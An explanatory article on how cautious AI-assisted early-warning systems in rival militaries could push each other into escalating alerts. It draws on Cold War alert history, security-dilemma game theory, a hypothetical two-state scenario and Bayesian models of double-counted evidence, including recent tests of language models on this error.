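# Automated early warning and precaution spirals between rival AI-assisted militaries

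## What is a precaution spiral between military warning systems?

A precaution spiral is a sequence of military alerts between two rivals. One state raises its readiness to protect itself, the other sees this as a sign of attack and raises its own readiness, and the first takes that response as confirmation of its fears. The phrase is a descriptive label, not an established term in strategy. Such a spiral is one form of inadvertent escalation, meaning escalation caused by deliberate acts whose effect on the rival nobody intended or foresaw.

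Militaries have long watched each other for signs of attack, and software can now do part of this work and suggest responses. If two rivals each had such software and both systems leaned towards caution, each system might recommend precautions that set off the other, creating a precaution spiral. Nobody has documented a spiral driven by AI on both sides, so the evidence covers only individual steps. US doctrine, training texts and declassified records document how a warning leads to a movement of forces and how analysts learn to interpret such movements by a rival, but they don't reliably show how often one side's precaution provokes the other's.

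### From a report to a change of posture

A warning begins when a sensor or a person detects something. For example, a satellite might photograph buses outside a barracks in a border district where a rival is calling up reservists. *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002), a textbook by a career US warning analyst, distinguishes indicators from indications. Analysts keep lists of indicators, which are steps a rival would be likely to take before a war. An indication is news that the rival has actually taken one of these steps. Grabo's examples of indications include a call-up of reservists, a deployment of forces and a military alert.

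Analysts or software then assess the call-up by weighing it against older reports and judging what it probably means. Grabo compared a collection of indications to courtroom testimony, from which a jury must still reach a verdict. She described warning as a hypothesis that can be "neither confirmed nor refuted until it is too late".

The assessment leads to a recommendation, such as to watch more closely, cancel leave or move aircraft away from their main base. A decision aid is software that assesses a situation or recommends an action, which a person may accept or reject. A commander or political leader then decides what to do, and may well do nothing. Grabo described a meeting where someone recalled that indications analysts had correctly forecast both the North Korean attack of 1950 and the Chinese intervention that followed, and a newcomer replied that the analysts couldn't have done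 a very good job because no one believed them.

If the leader does act, the state changes its posture, which is the readiness and placement of its forces, including their alert level. The rival's satellites and agents detect the change, and a second chain of the same kind begins in the rival state. Its result reaches the first state as a new report. The round-trip gain is the factor by which the first state's alert changes after the rival responds and the first state responds in turn. Alerts grow with each round trip if the gain is above 1 and die away if it is below 1.

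The US Department of Defense's *The Defense Warning Network* (2013), the directive that organises military warning, defines a warning as the communication of dangers implicit in a potential opponent's activities. These activities range upward from "routine defense measures" and include increases in readiness. The directive also defines an "operational warning", which may start planning or change the status of existing operations. A rival's defensive step can therefore lead to a change in US forces. If the rival has a similar directive, each military's precautions can trigger the other's, even if nobody intended this. The directive also calls for warning staff to inform decision-makers about unintended consequences of proposed US actions, at which point somebody might notice the loop.

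### Minutes and weeks

Early warning is the detection of an attack under way or about to begin. Grabo calls this tactical warning, in which radar or other sensors show that the attacking forces are already moving toward the target. In a nuclear missile attack, it leaves only minutes to respond. The radar network that the United States deployed in the early 1960s gave commanders 15 minutes, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a research institute that publishes declassified records. Robert McNamara, then secretary of defense, assured a senator in 1961 that this was enough time to assess the warning, convene the president and other leaders, and launch the bombers on alert and part of the missile force.

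Times this short led to launch on warning, which means firing nuclear weapons after sensors detect an attack but before it lands. This gets missiles out of their silos before the enemy can destroy them, but the sensors may be wrong, and commanders can't recall missiles as they can bombers. Paul Nitze, a veteran US official, thought the practice "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis.

Indications and warning is the slower work of inferring a rival's intentions from signs such as troop movements, communications and logistics. It takes hours to weeks, and Grabo thought analysts could judge war probable months ahead. She also observed that signs of an attack may decrease in the last days or weeks before it, because the preparations are complete. An analyst who knows this will not relax merely because the rival has gone quiet, so an alert is easier to raise than to lower.

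Mobilization means readying forces for war by calling up, arming, dispersing or moving them. It depends far more on this slower kind of warning, because no army can call up its reservists in fifteen minutes. A state that wants to mobilize before an attack therefore has to act on inference. Missile-warning radar detects objects in flight, so it can't detect a rival that has only put its crews on standby. Indications analysts look for such preparations and use a rival's precautions as evidence in judging whether it will attack. Grabo's original *A Handbook of Warning Intelligence*, which the Defense Intelligence Agency issued as a classified document in 1972, has a separate chapter on analyzing mobilization, alongside chapters on logistics and on tracking enemy units.

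After weeks of mutual alerts, a radar track that would have looked like a fault in quiet times may look like the start of an expected attack.

### Alert levels and mobilization

Armed forces define readiness levels in advance so that one order can change the readiness of many units at once. The Pentagon devised the Defense Condition (DEFCON) scale in 1959 (Burr and Kimball 2022, *Nuclear Threats and Alerts*). Lower numbers mean higher readiness. The levels below follow the Federation of American Scientists' *DEFCON DEFense CONdition*.

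| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| DEFCON 5 | Normal peacetime readiness |
| DEFCON 4 | Normal readiness with more intelligence work and tighter security |
| DEFCON 3 | Readiness above normal |
| DEFCON 2 | A further increase, short of the maximum |
| DEFCON 1 | Maximum readiness |

The United States has separate "emergency conditions" for missiles already in the air, and declaring one puts all other forces at DEFCON 1. The ordinary DEFCON levels, from 5 to 1, depend on how severe a situation is, so they change mainly in response to the slower kind of warning.

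DEFCONs were first used in May 1960, after the Soviet Union had shot down an American U-2 spy plane and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had walked out of a summit in Paris. American officials worried that the Soviets might move against the United States or its European allies. Thomas Gates, the secretary of defense, raised the alert from DEFCON 4 to DEFCON 3 as a "prudent" move, Burr and Kimball write. The episode shows how a threat assessment led to a higher alert, but not how Moscow interpreted the change. The National Security Archive's *Alerts, Crises, and DEFCONs* (2021) found that the United States "almost routinely" put forces on alert in crises between 1948 and the 1970s. Such displays could worry even an ally. State Department memos from 1959 record Canadian officials' fear that flights by nuclear-armed American bombers might trigger a war.

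A precaution spiral could end in pre-emption, in which one state strikes first because it believes the other is about to strike. American commanders wanted that option if they received long-range warning of a Soviet attack, and the first integrated US nuclear war plan, approved in 1960, included it. According to the National Security Archive, pre-emption depended on warning signs such as the enemy dispersing its nuclear forces. But a state that fears an attack also disperses its forces so that they will survive it. This is an example of the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself make another less secure.

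Dispersing aircraft can both strengthen and weaken what strategists call crisis stability, the degree to which neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. Aircraft spread over many airfields are harder to destroy, so a rival can expect to gain less by striking them first. But if the rival takes the dispersal as proof that an attack is coming, waiting also begins to look worse.

### False alarms and missed attacks

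A warning system can raise a false alarm, which warns of an attack that isn't coming, or miss an attack that is. Pearl Harbor is the standard American example of a missed attack. Grabo noted that Japan's military build-up and its aims in the Pacific were no secret, yet almost no one who mattered expected the attack. She traced the discipline of warning intelligence to shocks like this and to the early Cold War.

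Without better information, tuning a warning system to miss fewer attacks makes it raise more false alarms. A "cautious" system may be one designed to avoid missing attacks or one designed to avoid false alarms, and the two will recommend opposite actions on the same evidence. Precaution spirals come from the first kind of caution. An unnecessary alert is risky because the rival is watching, but to each side it seems minor compared with another Pearl Harbor.

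### Accidents, threats and single errors

A precaution spiral can run for weeks on orders that officers sign, without autonomous weapons and without anyone firing a shot. Much public worry about military AI concerns machines that fire by themselves. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, describes a "nightmare scenario" in which a machine selects a target and attacks it without human oversight, but considers fully autonomous lethal weapons a fairly remote possibility and says that most military AI supports human decisions.

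Taking a precaution also differs from raising an alert to win concessions. In October 1969 President Richard Nixon secretly ordered nuclear forces to a higher alert, hoping to worry Moscow into helping him settle the Vietnam War. Bombers with nuclear weapons flew long sorties over northern Alaska. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, Henry Kissinger and the National Security Council ordered DEFCON 3 to warn the Soviets against sending troops to Egypt. According to Burr and Kimball, the first alert won no Soviet help over Vietnam, and the second disconcerted the Soviets without drawing a reaction. Leaders who use an alert this way want the rival to notice and feel pressure, while a state that takes a precaution would prefer that the rival attach no importance to it. But the bombers look the same to the rival in both cases, and a threat mistaken for preparation for war could start a spiral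 as easily as a precaution could.

A single false alarm also differs from a precaution spiral. In September 1983, a new Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, doubted that the United States would attack with so few and did not report an attack. The system had misread sunlight passing through clouds, and the error would have become clear when no missiles arrived. In a precaution spiral, every report may be true. The rival has moved its aircraft and called up its reservists, and only the conclusion about its intentions is wrong. Better sensors would confirm the movements but would not correct that conclusion.

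### Where AI could enter the chain

Software can take part in any of these steps. American early-warning systems already use partly automated methods to detect and track launches, and human operators interpret the results (Agahi, 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*). AI could also combine satellite and radar data with other intelligence, compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, spot a faulty sensor, and organise the information decision-makers see. Several of these uses should reduce false alarms. In 2024 the defence contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software to remove false missile tracks.

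Those gains are mostly on the fast side of warning. Physics and records of past launches can help determine whether an object is a missile, but judging whether a dispersal is defensive depends on what a government intends. Agahi cautions that even for a detected launch, judging the threat takes political and military context that AI systems may lack. A half-finished mobilization requires even more interpretation.

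AI may also influence a decision indirectly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025) describes nuclear command, control and communications as a "system of systems" that includes warning and decision support. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into the core of this system. But Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, thought it "all but certain" that AI would enter neighbouring systems, including intelligence sensors and conventional weapons. An analyst might summarise a rival's troop movements with a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that can analyse, advise and choose actions in words. The leader who reads the final assessment may never learn that an LLM was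 used.

The spiral can continue even if a person approves every step. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which Shanahan expects to be worst under stress and time pressure. But the spiral can continue without this bias, because a careful officer who checks the report will find that the rival's aircraft have moved. The recommended response is modest and easy to reverse, and an officer who refuses it will be blamed if an attack comes. Approval is sensible on the evidence available to the officer, who sees only one side's chain of warning and response, while the loop runs through both sides' chains. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their agreement did not cover changes of alert level.

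Messmer suggests that faster analysis could instead give leaders more time to decide and de-escalate. The extra time would help most if they used it to find out why the rival had moved.

### Two states disperse their aircraft

Two hypothetical states, Tarn and Orsa, face each other across a narrow sea and have long disputed the islands in it. Neither plans to attack. Orsa sends fuel trucks to a coastal air base for an unannounced winter exercise. Advance notice would have been a confidence-building measure, an arrangement that lowers the risk of misreading without limiting weapons. Tarn's warning software flags the trucks as unusual. The analyst on duty thinks an exercise is the most likely explanation but cannot rule out something worse, and the software recommends moving Tarn's fighters from their main base to smaller airfields. The air commander agrees, to be safe. The move threatens nobody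 and can be reversed in the morning.

Orsa's satellites photograph Tarn's empty aircraft parking areas. Orsa's software has learned that air forces scatter their planes when they expect to be bombed, and that a state expects to be bombed when it is about to start a war. Orsa's generals know that their own trucks were there for an exercise, so they do not consider that Tarn might be reacting to the trucks. Like Tarn, they disperse their aircraft as a precaution.

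The exercise theory now looks weak in Tarn, since air forces do not usually scatter their planes for a winter exercise. The software raises its estimate of an attack and recommends recalling air-defence crews from leave. The minister reads the evidence, finds it accurate and signs the recall order. Orsa sees the crews return and calls up reservists along the coast. Tarn's analysts mark the reserve call-up as observed on their indicator list.

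## Why can two defensive states alarm each other?

Tarn and Orsa each wanted only to be safe, yet each frightened the other. The political scientist Herz (1950) named this problem in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*. Herz argued that groups living side by side without a common government have to worry about attack, so they gather power to protect themselves. Their neighbours then feel less secure and prepare for the worst, which gives the first group a reason to gather more. Herz thought the pattern was as old as human society and saw the nuclear standoff of 1950 as its most extreme form.

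Herz was writing about power that states build up over years, but his reasoning also applies to alerts, which take hours or days. The Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the ‘Security Dilemma’?* counts putting forces on alert among the steps that create a security dilemma, along with building weapons and forming alliances. A state can reverse an alert more easily than an arms programme, but its rival has far less time to work out what the alert means.

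### A game of alerts

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the American political scientist Robert Jervis compared the problem to a stag hunt described by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. The hunters all eat well if they trap the stag together, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Everyone prefers stag, yet a hunter will settle for a rabbit if he doubts the others will stay. Jervis added that a hunter who voices such doubts makes the others more likely to leave.

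Alerts can take the same form. Suppose Tarn and Orsa must each choose once, at the same time, whether to stand down or go on alert. The payoffs are invented, and Tarn's comes first in each pair.

| | Orsa stands down | Orsa goes on alert |
|---|---|---|
| **Tarn stands down** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Tarn goes on alert** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Neither state wants to exploit the other, since a state that goes on alert alone gets 3 and would have gotten 4 by standing down too. The danger is in standing down while the rival prepares, which leaves a state with 0.

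Let *p* be the probability Tarn assigns to Orsa standing down. If Tarn stands down, it expects 4*p*. If it goes on alert, it expects 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which is 2 + *p*. Standing down is better only if 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, so *p* must be above two-thirds. If Tarn is 60% sure that Orsa will stand down, it expects 2.4 from standing down and 2.6 from going on alert, so it goes on alert even though it thinks Orsa probably won't.

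If an unready state could lose its whole air force on the ground, the 0 becomes −6. Standing down is then worth 4*p* − 6(1 − *p*), or 10*p* − 6, and is the better choice only if *p* is above eight-ninths. If Tarn is 80% sure of Orsa, it would stand down in the first game but go on alert in the second, even though Orsa is just as trustworthy as before. Tarn now has more to fear from being unready, so mutual restraint requires more trust.

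Jervis thought this fear drives the security dilemma more than anything else. A state that can survive a surprise attack can wait to see what its rival does before responding. His example was Britain, which could take a relaxed view of trouble on the Continent after the Napoleonic Wars because it was an island. Austria had strong neighbours on every side and could not wait for an aggressor to reveal itself.

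The game has two stable outcomes. If each state expects the other to stand down, both do so. If each expects the other to go on alert, both go on alert, because a payoff of 2 is better than 0 (and much better than −6). One nervous state may be enough to move both from standing down to being on alert. If Orsa knows that Tarn will stand down only when it is at least 89% sure that Orsa will too, Orsa has less reason to expect Tarn to stand down and may go on alert first.

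All this assumes that each state knows the other has nothing to gain from a lone alert. If a lone alerter got 5, going on alert would be the better choice whatever the rival did. The game would become a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Acharya and Ramsay modelled states that receive unclear signals about the advantage of acting alone and cannot be certain which of the two games they are playing. Analysts in Orsa face that uncertainty when they look at Tarn's empty parking areas.

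### Fear of the other side's fear

By October 1957 the United States was placing up to a third of its bombers on fifteen-minute alert. In April 1958 Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, described what might happen if American bombers took off on a false warning while Soviet bombers were also in the air. The two fleets would sight each other over the Arctic, and each would conclude that the other had attacked. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, asked that month whether the Soviets might mistake such flights for a real attack and strike first. No such meeting of bombers took place. *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (Wilson 2019) recounts both men's fears as background to the work of Thomas Schelling, an economist who was then writing about surprise attack.

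Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether each side's fear of the other's fear could make an attack more likely. The paper, which later became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), opens with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think that the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder thinks the burglar is about to, and so on.

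Schelling first tried to reproduce this with two rational players. Peace was worth 1 to each player, and a simultaneous attack was worth 0. If only one attacked, the attacker got 0.5 and the victim got −0.5. Each player also had some chance of attacking when he shouldn't, through irrationality or a mistake, and both players knew both chances. When the chance was 0.2 for each, holding back was worth 0.64 and attacking was worth 0.4, so both held back. When it was 0.8 for each, holding back was worth 0.04 and attacking was worth 0.1, so both attacked.

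Schelling was surprised to find that the fears did not multiply. With these payoffs, a player should hold back as long as the rival's chance of a mistaken attack is below one half. If both chances are below that limit, each player can see that the other has no reason to attack in self-defence, so further layers of suspicion give neither a reason to attack. If either chance is above it, both attack at once, without a gradual build-up of fear.

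This result is reassuring for rivals who know each other's payoffs and error rates, but real militaries seldom know these. Schelling also found two ways the spiral can still occur. First, the householder may shoot out of nervousness, without calculating. The burglar sees that nervousness and becomes more nervous himself, which frightens the householder further. Second, calm players who rely on imperfect warning systems can enter the same spiral if they make those systems more sensitive as the danger seems to grow.

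The simpler game implies that a state can gain by making itself less able to surprise its rival, or even by paying to improve the rival's warning system. Schelling compared the two sides to distrustful business partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because otherwise they can't do business.

### Frightened defenders and real aggressors

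If Orsa sees Tarn disperse its aircraft, should it respond firmly or try to reassure Tarn? In an earlier book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis set out two models that give opposite answers. In the deterrence model, the rival is an aggressor looking for weakness, and a state that fails to respond invites an attack. In the spiral model, the rival is frightened, and a firm response confirms its fears. Jervis thought that people who argued over the models mostly disagreed about what a particular rival wanted, and he didn't declare either model right.

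A government can mistake either case for the other. Jervis blamed many unnecessary conflicts on leaders who know their own intentions are peaceful and assume the rival knows it too. If the rival arms, they conclude it must be planning aggression, because they believe it has nothing to fear. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson told a Senate committee that the new NATO treaty was aimed solely at armed aggression. He said that any nation that objected should remember the biblical line about the guilty who flee when nobody is chasing them. Orsa's generals reason the same way about their fuel trucks.

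Mistaking an aggressive state for a defensive one may be worse than the reverse. British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances, partly because they believed the First World War had been an avoidable mistake. Jervis thought their policy was well designed for a Germany that accepted the existing order, but that it helped to destroy Europe.

A warning system that mistakes a defender for an aggressor raises an unnecessary alert, while one that mistakes an aggressor for a defender misses an attack. Training the software on more past attacks would help it recognise what an aggressor does, but wouldn't necessarily help it recognise a frightened defender, who does many of the same things.

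### Which precautions alarm a rival?

Some precautions alarm a rival more than others, and Jervis singled out two variables that affect how much. One is the offence-defence balance, which is whether it is easier to destroy a rival's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. The other is whether a rival can tell defensive weapons and policies from offensive ones.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
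|---|---|---|
| **Hard to tell defence from offence** | Most dangerous: peaceful states act like aggressors | A security dilemma, but both sides may still feel secure |
| **Easy to tell defence from offence** | No dilemma, but an aggressor may still attack | Safest |

Jervis thought most of history came closest to the upper right of this table, and Europe before 1914 to the upper left.

The balance between offence and defence affects how far a reaction goes. When defence has the advantage, a state can answer a rival's build-up with a smaller one of its own, and the rival's next step will be smaller again. The round-trip gain is below 1, so the process settles. Jervis was describing arms spending, which a government can adjust in small amounts. Alert levels, however, move in fixed steps, so a state may be unable to make a small response.

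The balance also affects whether anyone gains by moving first. In September 1939, after Britain and France declared war on Germany, the armies on the Western Front hurried into defensive positions. The Allies never seriously considered attacking while the Germans were busy in Poland, because almost everyone except Hitler expected an attack in the west to fail. Armies can therefore mobilize fully without either side feeling it must strike first.

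*Dispersed aircraft.* Jervis observed that a state has to use highly vulnerable weapons before the enemy destroys them. Aircraft parked in rows at one base are vulnerable, and scattering them relieves the pressure to use them early. Schelling, in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, similarly wanted forces that could survive a strike and respond with care. But Jervis also noted that criminals as well as policemen can use bulletproof vests, and an aggressor would likewise scatter its aircraft to protect them from retaliation.

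Tarn's recall of its air-defence crews is ambiguous in the same way. Anti-aircraft weapons can make an attack possible, even though they look purely defensive because they can only be used once the enemy's aircraft arrive. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences to cover the battlefield.

A submarine armed with nuclear missiles is safer at sea than in port, and its missiles are of little use against the rival's submarines. Jervis argued that if both sides relied on such vessels, each could add to its force without the other needing to respond. Attack submarines are harder to judge, because they can protect shipping or hunt the rival's missile submarines. An analyst who sees empty berths therefore has to find out which kind has left. Jervis also assumed in 1978 that submarine missiles were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets. That assumption is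 now weaker, because *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, by the historian Francis Gavin, lists the later Trident D-5 submarine missile among the weapons that the United States developed to hit an enemy's forces. A missile submarine leaving port can now look like preparation for a first strike as well as a way to survive one.

*Reserve call-ups.* Jervis put citizen militias near the defensive end of the scale, partly because they serve for short periods and take a long time to mobilize. In quiet times this slowness reassures a rival, who would see an attack coming. It can alarm the rival in a crisis, because a state has to start its call-up well before it expects to need the reservists. If the rival also depends on reservists, being unready becomes worse for it with each day it waits, much like the change from 0 to −6. Orsa's reservists might man coastal defences or board landing ships,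 and the first days of a call-up look the same either way.

Jervis classed warning systems as purely defensive because they can't take territory or make a first strike easier. That description fits a radar, but it fits less well when software also recommends dispersals and call-ups, because the rival will judge the system by the movements that follow.

### Can a peaceful state prove that it is peaceful?

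If the problem is uncertainty about motives, a state that wants only security might show that this is all it wants. Andrew Kydd, a political scientist, argued in *Sheep in Sheep's Clothing* (1997) that such states can usually do so with costly signals. These are acts an aggressor would be unwilling to imitate, such as giving up forces it would need for an attack. A promise of peaceful intent is easy to make, so an aggressor would make it too. On this view, states that seek only security should eventually recognise each other, and a war usually means that at least one side is aggressive.

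This is a serious objection to the idea that defensive states are bound to collide, but it has less force in a fast-moving crisis. Tarn could signal its intentions by leaving its aircraft in rows where Orsa's satellites can photograph them. An aggressor that expected retaliation would hesitate to do this. A frightened defender would hesitate too, because it would be accepting the risk of −6 that made it nervous, and the signal is most dangerous to send when the two sides trust each other least.

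Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argued more narrowly than Kydd that states can reveal their motives without endangering themselves only when offence and defence are distinguishable and neither has the advantage. If defence is much stronger, everyone adopts defensive forces, so having them proves little and only a large concession will persuade a rival. Rivals can rarely tell whether dispersals and reserve call-ups are offensive or defensive. Fearon pointed out that Kydd's formal models allow only one round of arming before the states decide whether to attack, so they are poorly suited to studying how successive moves build on each other. Kydd's argument still holds for rivals with months or years to reassure each other, but it does not settle what happens over a few nights of alerts.

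Better reasoning may not be enough to prevent spirals, though an unemotional machine might avoid the errors of leaders who misread each other. Glaser (1997) argues in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* that the security dilemma gives the spiral model a rational foundation, so states with compatible goals can still end up in competition or at war. Tarn made no mistake in the game when it went on alert at 60% confidence. A better assessment would help only if it raised that confidence.

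### How often does alarm lead to war?

Dan Reiter, another political scientist, examined the last step, from fearing an attack to striking first. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), he counted only three pre-emptive wars since 1816: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War and the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. Historians might add or remove a case, but wars rarely begin this way. Mutual alerts have almost never led to war, and anyone who expects them to do so regularly has to explain that record.

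Gavin makes a broader historical case against Schelling and his colleagues, who feared surprise attacks, accidental wars, inadvertent escalation and arms races. Gavin finds little evidence that any of these has been a main cause of modern wars. Pearl Harbor surprised American commanders, but war with Japan was already likely. The Roosevelt administration had demanded that Japan leave its alliance with Germany and Italy and give up its holdings in China, and both governments understood that this might lead to war. The most intense arms race of the mid-nineteenth century, between the British and French navies, ended without a war. Gavin adds that most historians now attribute the First World War more to political decisions than to mobilization timetables.

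Gavin also found a contradiction in Schelling's own advice. While Schelling was writing about how to prevent a war that neither superpower wanted, he was advising President John F. Kennedy on how to exploit the risk of one. In a memo during the 1961 Berlin crisis, he proposed that any use of nuclear weapons should aim mainly to show resolve and raise the Soviets' sense of danger, and only secondarily to destroy targets. Paul Nitze, then a senior Pentagon official, objected that the Soviets might answer three weapons with six, and that somebody would eventually decide to strike first on a large scale. If a state might raise the danger on purpose, its rival has more reason to distrust an alert that really is a precaution.

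Gavin's history is a good reason to look first at the political dispute. Fuel trucks at a coastal base would hardly trouble Tarn if the two states did not both claim the islands, and settling that dispute would do more for peace than changing any software. But the dispute has lasted for decades, so it doesn't explain why both air forces scattered their planes on the same night. It can make each state suspicious of the other, and their reactions to each other's precautions can then raise the alert.

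Reiter's count also doesn't test this earlier step, because it lists only wars and so excludes states that mobilized against each other and then sent their reservists home without fighting. In the game, mutual alert is an equilibrium in which nobody attacks. Each state gets 2 when it could have had 4, but neither can do better by standing down alone. Whether one of them then strikes depends on a separate calculation about who would gain by going first, and both may gain nothing from it even while their armies are fully mobilized.

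## How could two cautious warning systems drive each other upward?

In the game of alerts, Tarn and Orsa each chose once, simultaneously. In a crisis, each state sees what the other has done and chooses again, so one precaution can lead to the next. A small model shows how this could happen between two decision aids that both calculate accurately. All its numbers are invented, and nobody has measured their equivalents in a real military. The model covers how an aid assesses a report and what it recommends, and it assumes that commanders accept the recommendation.

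### When is an alert worth its cost?

A needless alert costs a state something, such as fuel and lost training. Call this cost *C*. Being caught unready costs far more; call that loss *L*. If the chance of attack is *p*, going on alert wastes *C* with probability 1 − *p*, while doing nothing loses *L* with probability *p*. An alert is the cheaper choice when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means

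*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If *L* is 99 times *C*, the threshold is 1%. An aid that follows this rule will recommend an alert even when it estimates a 98% chance of peace, and given that ratio, the recommendation is sensible.

Suppose Tarn's aid starts each week by assuming a 0.1% chance that Orsa is about to attack. It gives a warning before 90% of attacks and also in 2% of peaceful weeks, or about one false alarm a year. Over 100,000 weeks, it would warn of 90 out of 100 attacks and raise 1,998 false alarms in the 99,900 peaceful weeks. Only 90 of the 2,088 warnings, or 4.3%, would be real. So when Orsa's fuel trucks set off a warning, the aid estimates a 4.3% chance of attack and recommends that Tarn disperse its aircraft. The warning is probably false, but ignoring it has an expected loss of 4.3*C*, compared with less than *C* for acting on it.

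The result depends heavily on the starting estimate. If it were 0.01%, the same warning would raise it to only 0.45%, and Tarn's aircraft would stay where they were. If a crisis had already raised it to 1%, the warning would take it to 31%. Surprise attacks are rare, so there is little evidence for choosing among these figures. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, a study of the US nuclear warning system, treats this as one of the main problems with the method.

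In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018) built a fuller model for an intelligence analyst who must repeatedly choose between warning a leader and waiting for another signal. They added lead time, the notice a planned response needs. A warning that comes too late for the response counts as a missed attack, so a slow response such as a mobilization must begin on weaker evidence. They tested the model on the ten days before Pearl Harbor, when the Japanese carriers kept radio silence, and found that the silence itself provided considerable information.

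In the model, an alert changes the losses from an attack but not what the adversary does next. That is reasonable if the adversary is a fleet that has already sailed with orders to attack. It doesn't fit Tarn's situation, because Orsa is watching and has not decided to attack anyone.

Tarn could include Orsa's reaction in the cost of an alert. Leaving it out amounts to assuming that a needless alert has no chance of provoking a war. Suppose the chance were 5%, and the war would be as costly as being caught unready. The cost of a needless alert would rise from *C* to about 6*C* and the threshold from 1% to 5.7%, so the aid would leave the aircraft alone at 4.3%. The recommendation changes once the chance of provoking a war passes about 3.5%.

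### Mistaking a reaction for confirmation

Orsa's satellites photograph Tarn's empty parking areas. Orsa's aid also starts with a 0.1% chance that its rival is about to attack. It uses a 95% chance that Tarn would go on alert before an attack and a 2% chance that Tarn would do so in a peaceful week. The 2% is accurate, since Tarn's aid raises false alarms that often. Orsa's estimate rises to 4.5%, and Orsa disperses its aircraft too.

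Tarn's aid now uses Orsa's dispersal to update the chance of an attack. The calculation is easiest in odds, and a 4.3% chance is odds of 45 to 999. The aid multiplies these odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely Orsa would be to disperse if it were planning an attack than if it weren't. If Tarn's aid also assumes that its rival goes on alert before 95% of attacks and in 2% of peaceful weeks, the ratio is 47.5. The odds then rise to about 2.1 to 1, which is a 68% chance of attack.

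But the 2% applies to an ordinary peaceful week, and Tarn had just scattered its planes. Suppose a peaceful Orsa would notice that and respond by dispersing 90% of the time. The ratio is then only 95 to 90, and Tarn's estimate moves from 4.3% to 4.5%. Tarn learns almost nothing about Orsa's plans from the dispersal because its own move caused it.

The model centres on this mistake. Both calculations use the same photographs and the same rule of probability, and differ only in the assumed chance that a peaceful Orsa would answer Tarn's alert.

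| Chance that a peaceful Orsa answers Tarn's alert | Tarn's estimate of attack after Orsa answers |
|---|---|
| 2% | 68% |
| 10% | 30% |
| 50% | 7.9% |
| 90% | 4.5% |

Tarn can't tell which row applies without knowing how Orsa's warning system treats Tarn's own moves, which Orsa has good reason to keep secret. The mistake also compounds if Orsa takes a further step and Tarn's aid again treats it as independent evidence. The estimate then reaches 99%, even though Tarn provoked two of the three reports behind it.

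Engineers who combine data from sensor networks call a closely related error "data incest". *Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks* (2013) describes it as the inadvertent reuse of earlier agents' actions, which biases the final estimate. In an example from *Interactive Sensing in Social Networks* (2013), one agent's information comes back to it by a second route, and the agent counts it twice. Orsa is reacting to Tarn's aircraft rather than repeating Tarn's opinion, but Tarn's aid makes a similar error by treating a reaction it prompted as new outside information.

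Tarn usually can't trace where a report came from, as an engineer often can, and better image analysis wouldn't solve the problem. Bara (2026) proved in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* that no rule based only on the reports can always tell a copy from independent confirmation. Suppose two reports agree and each is right 70% of the time. If one is a copy of the other, the chance that they are right is still 70%, but if they are independent, it is 84.5%. Any single estimate must therefore be wrong by at least seven percentage points in one of the two cases. A photograph of an empty airfield is similarly ambiguous, because it looks the same whether Orsa is preparing to attack or is afraid of Tarn.

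An American missile warning rule was once open to a similar error. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in the appendix to *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, quote the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair on NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missile attack. NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and positive signs from any two were enough for high confidence. Blair feared that a tense period plus one false alarm from a sensor could convince NORAD that a Soviet attack was under way. In a crisis, NORAD would also have treated an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack, in case saboteurs had caused it. If the Soviets were on alert because the Americans were, the United States would have partly caused one of the two signs itself.

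### Can language models count evidence correctly?

The best current language models can avoid double counting if they are told how the reports are related. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models six reports from two sources and stated exactly how closely each source's reports depended on one another. In one condition, three agreeing reports from a source were worth 1.702 independent ones. Claude Opus 5.5 gave them a weight of 1.700 and GPT-6.1 Sol 1.702. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, without extended reasoning, did much worse and counted three identical copies as 2.9 separate reports.

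The same experiment tested a simple remedy, an instruction to count each source only once. This instruction made the two stronger models less accurate when the reports were independent, because they discarded good evidence. Tarn would face the same problem if it ignored everything Orsa did after Tarn's own alert, since Orsa might really be preparing to attack.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, came closer to Tarn's situation by feeding a model's own answers back to it. Two small models each read a chain of eight reports. Each report quoted that model's previous answer, and labels showed that none added evidence. After ordinary training on the task, the models still shifted their odds by a factor of roughly three. Training them to account for where reports came from cut this shift by about 90%.

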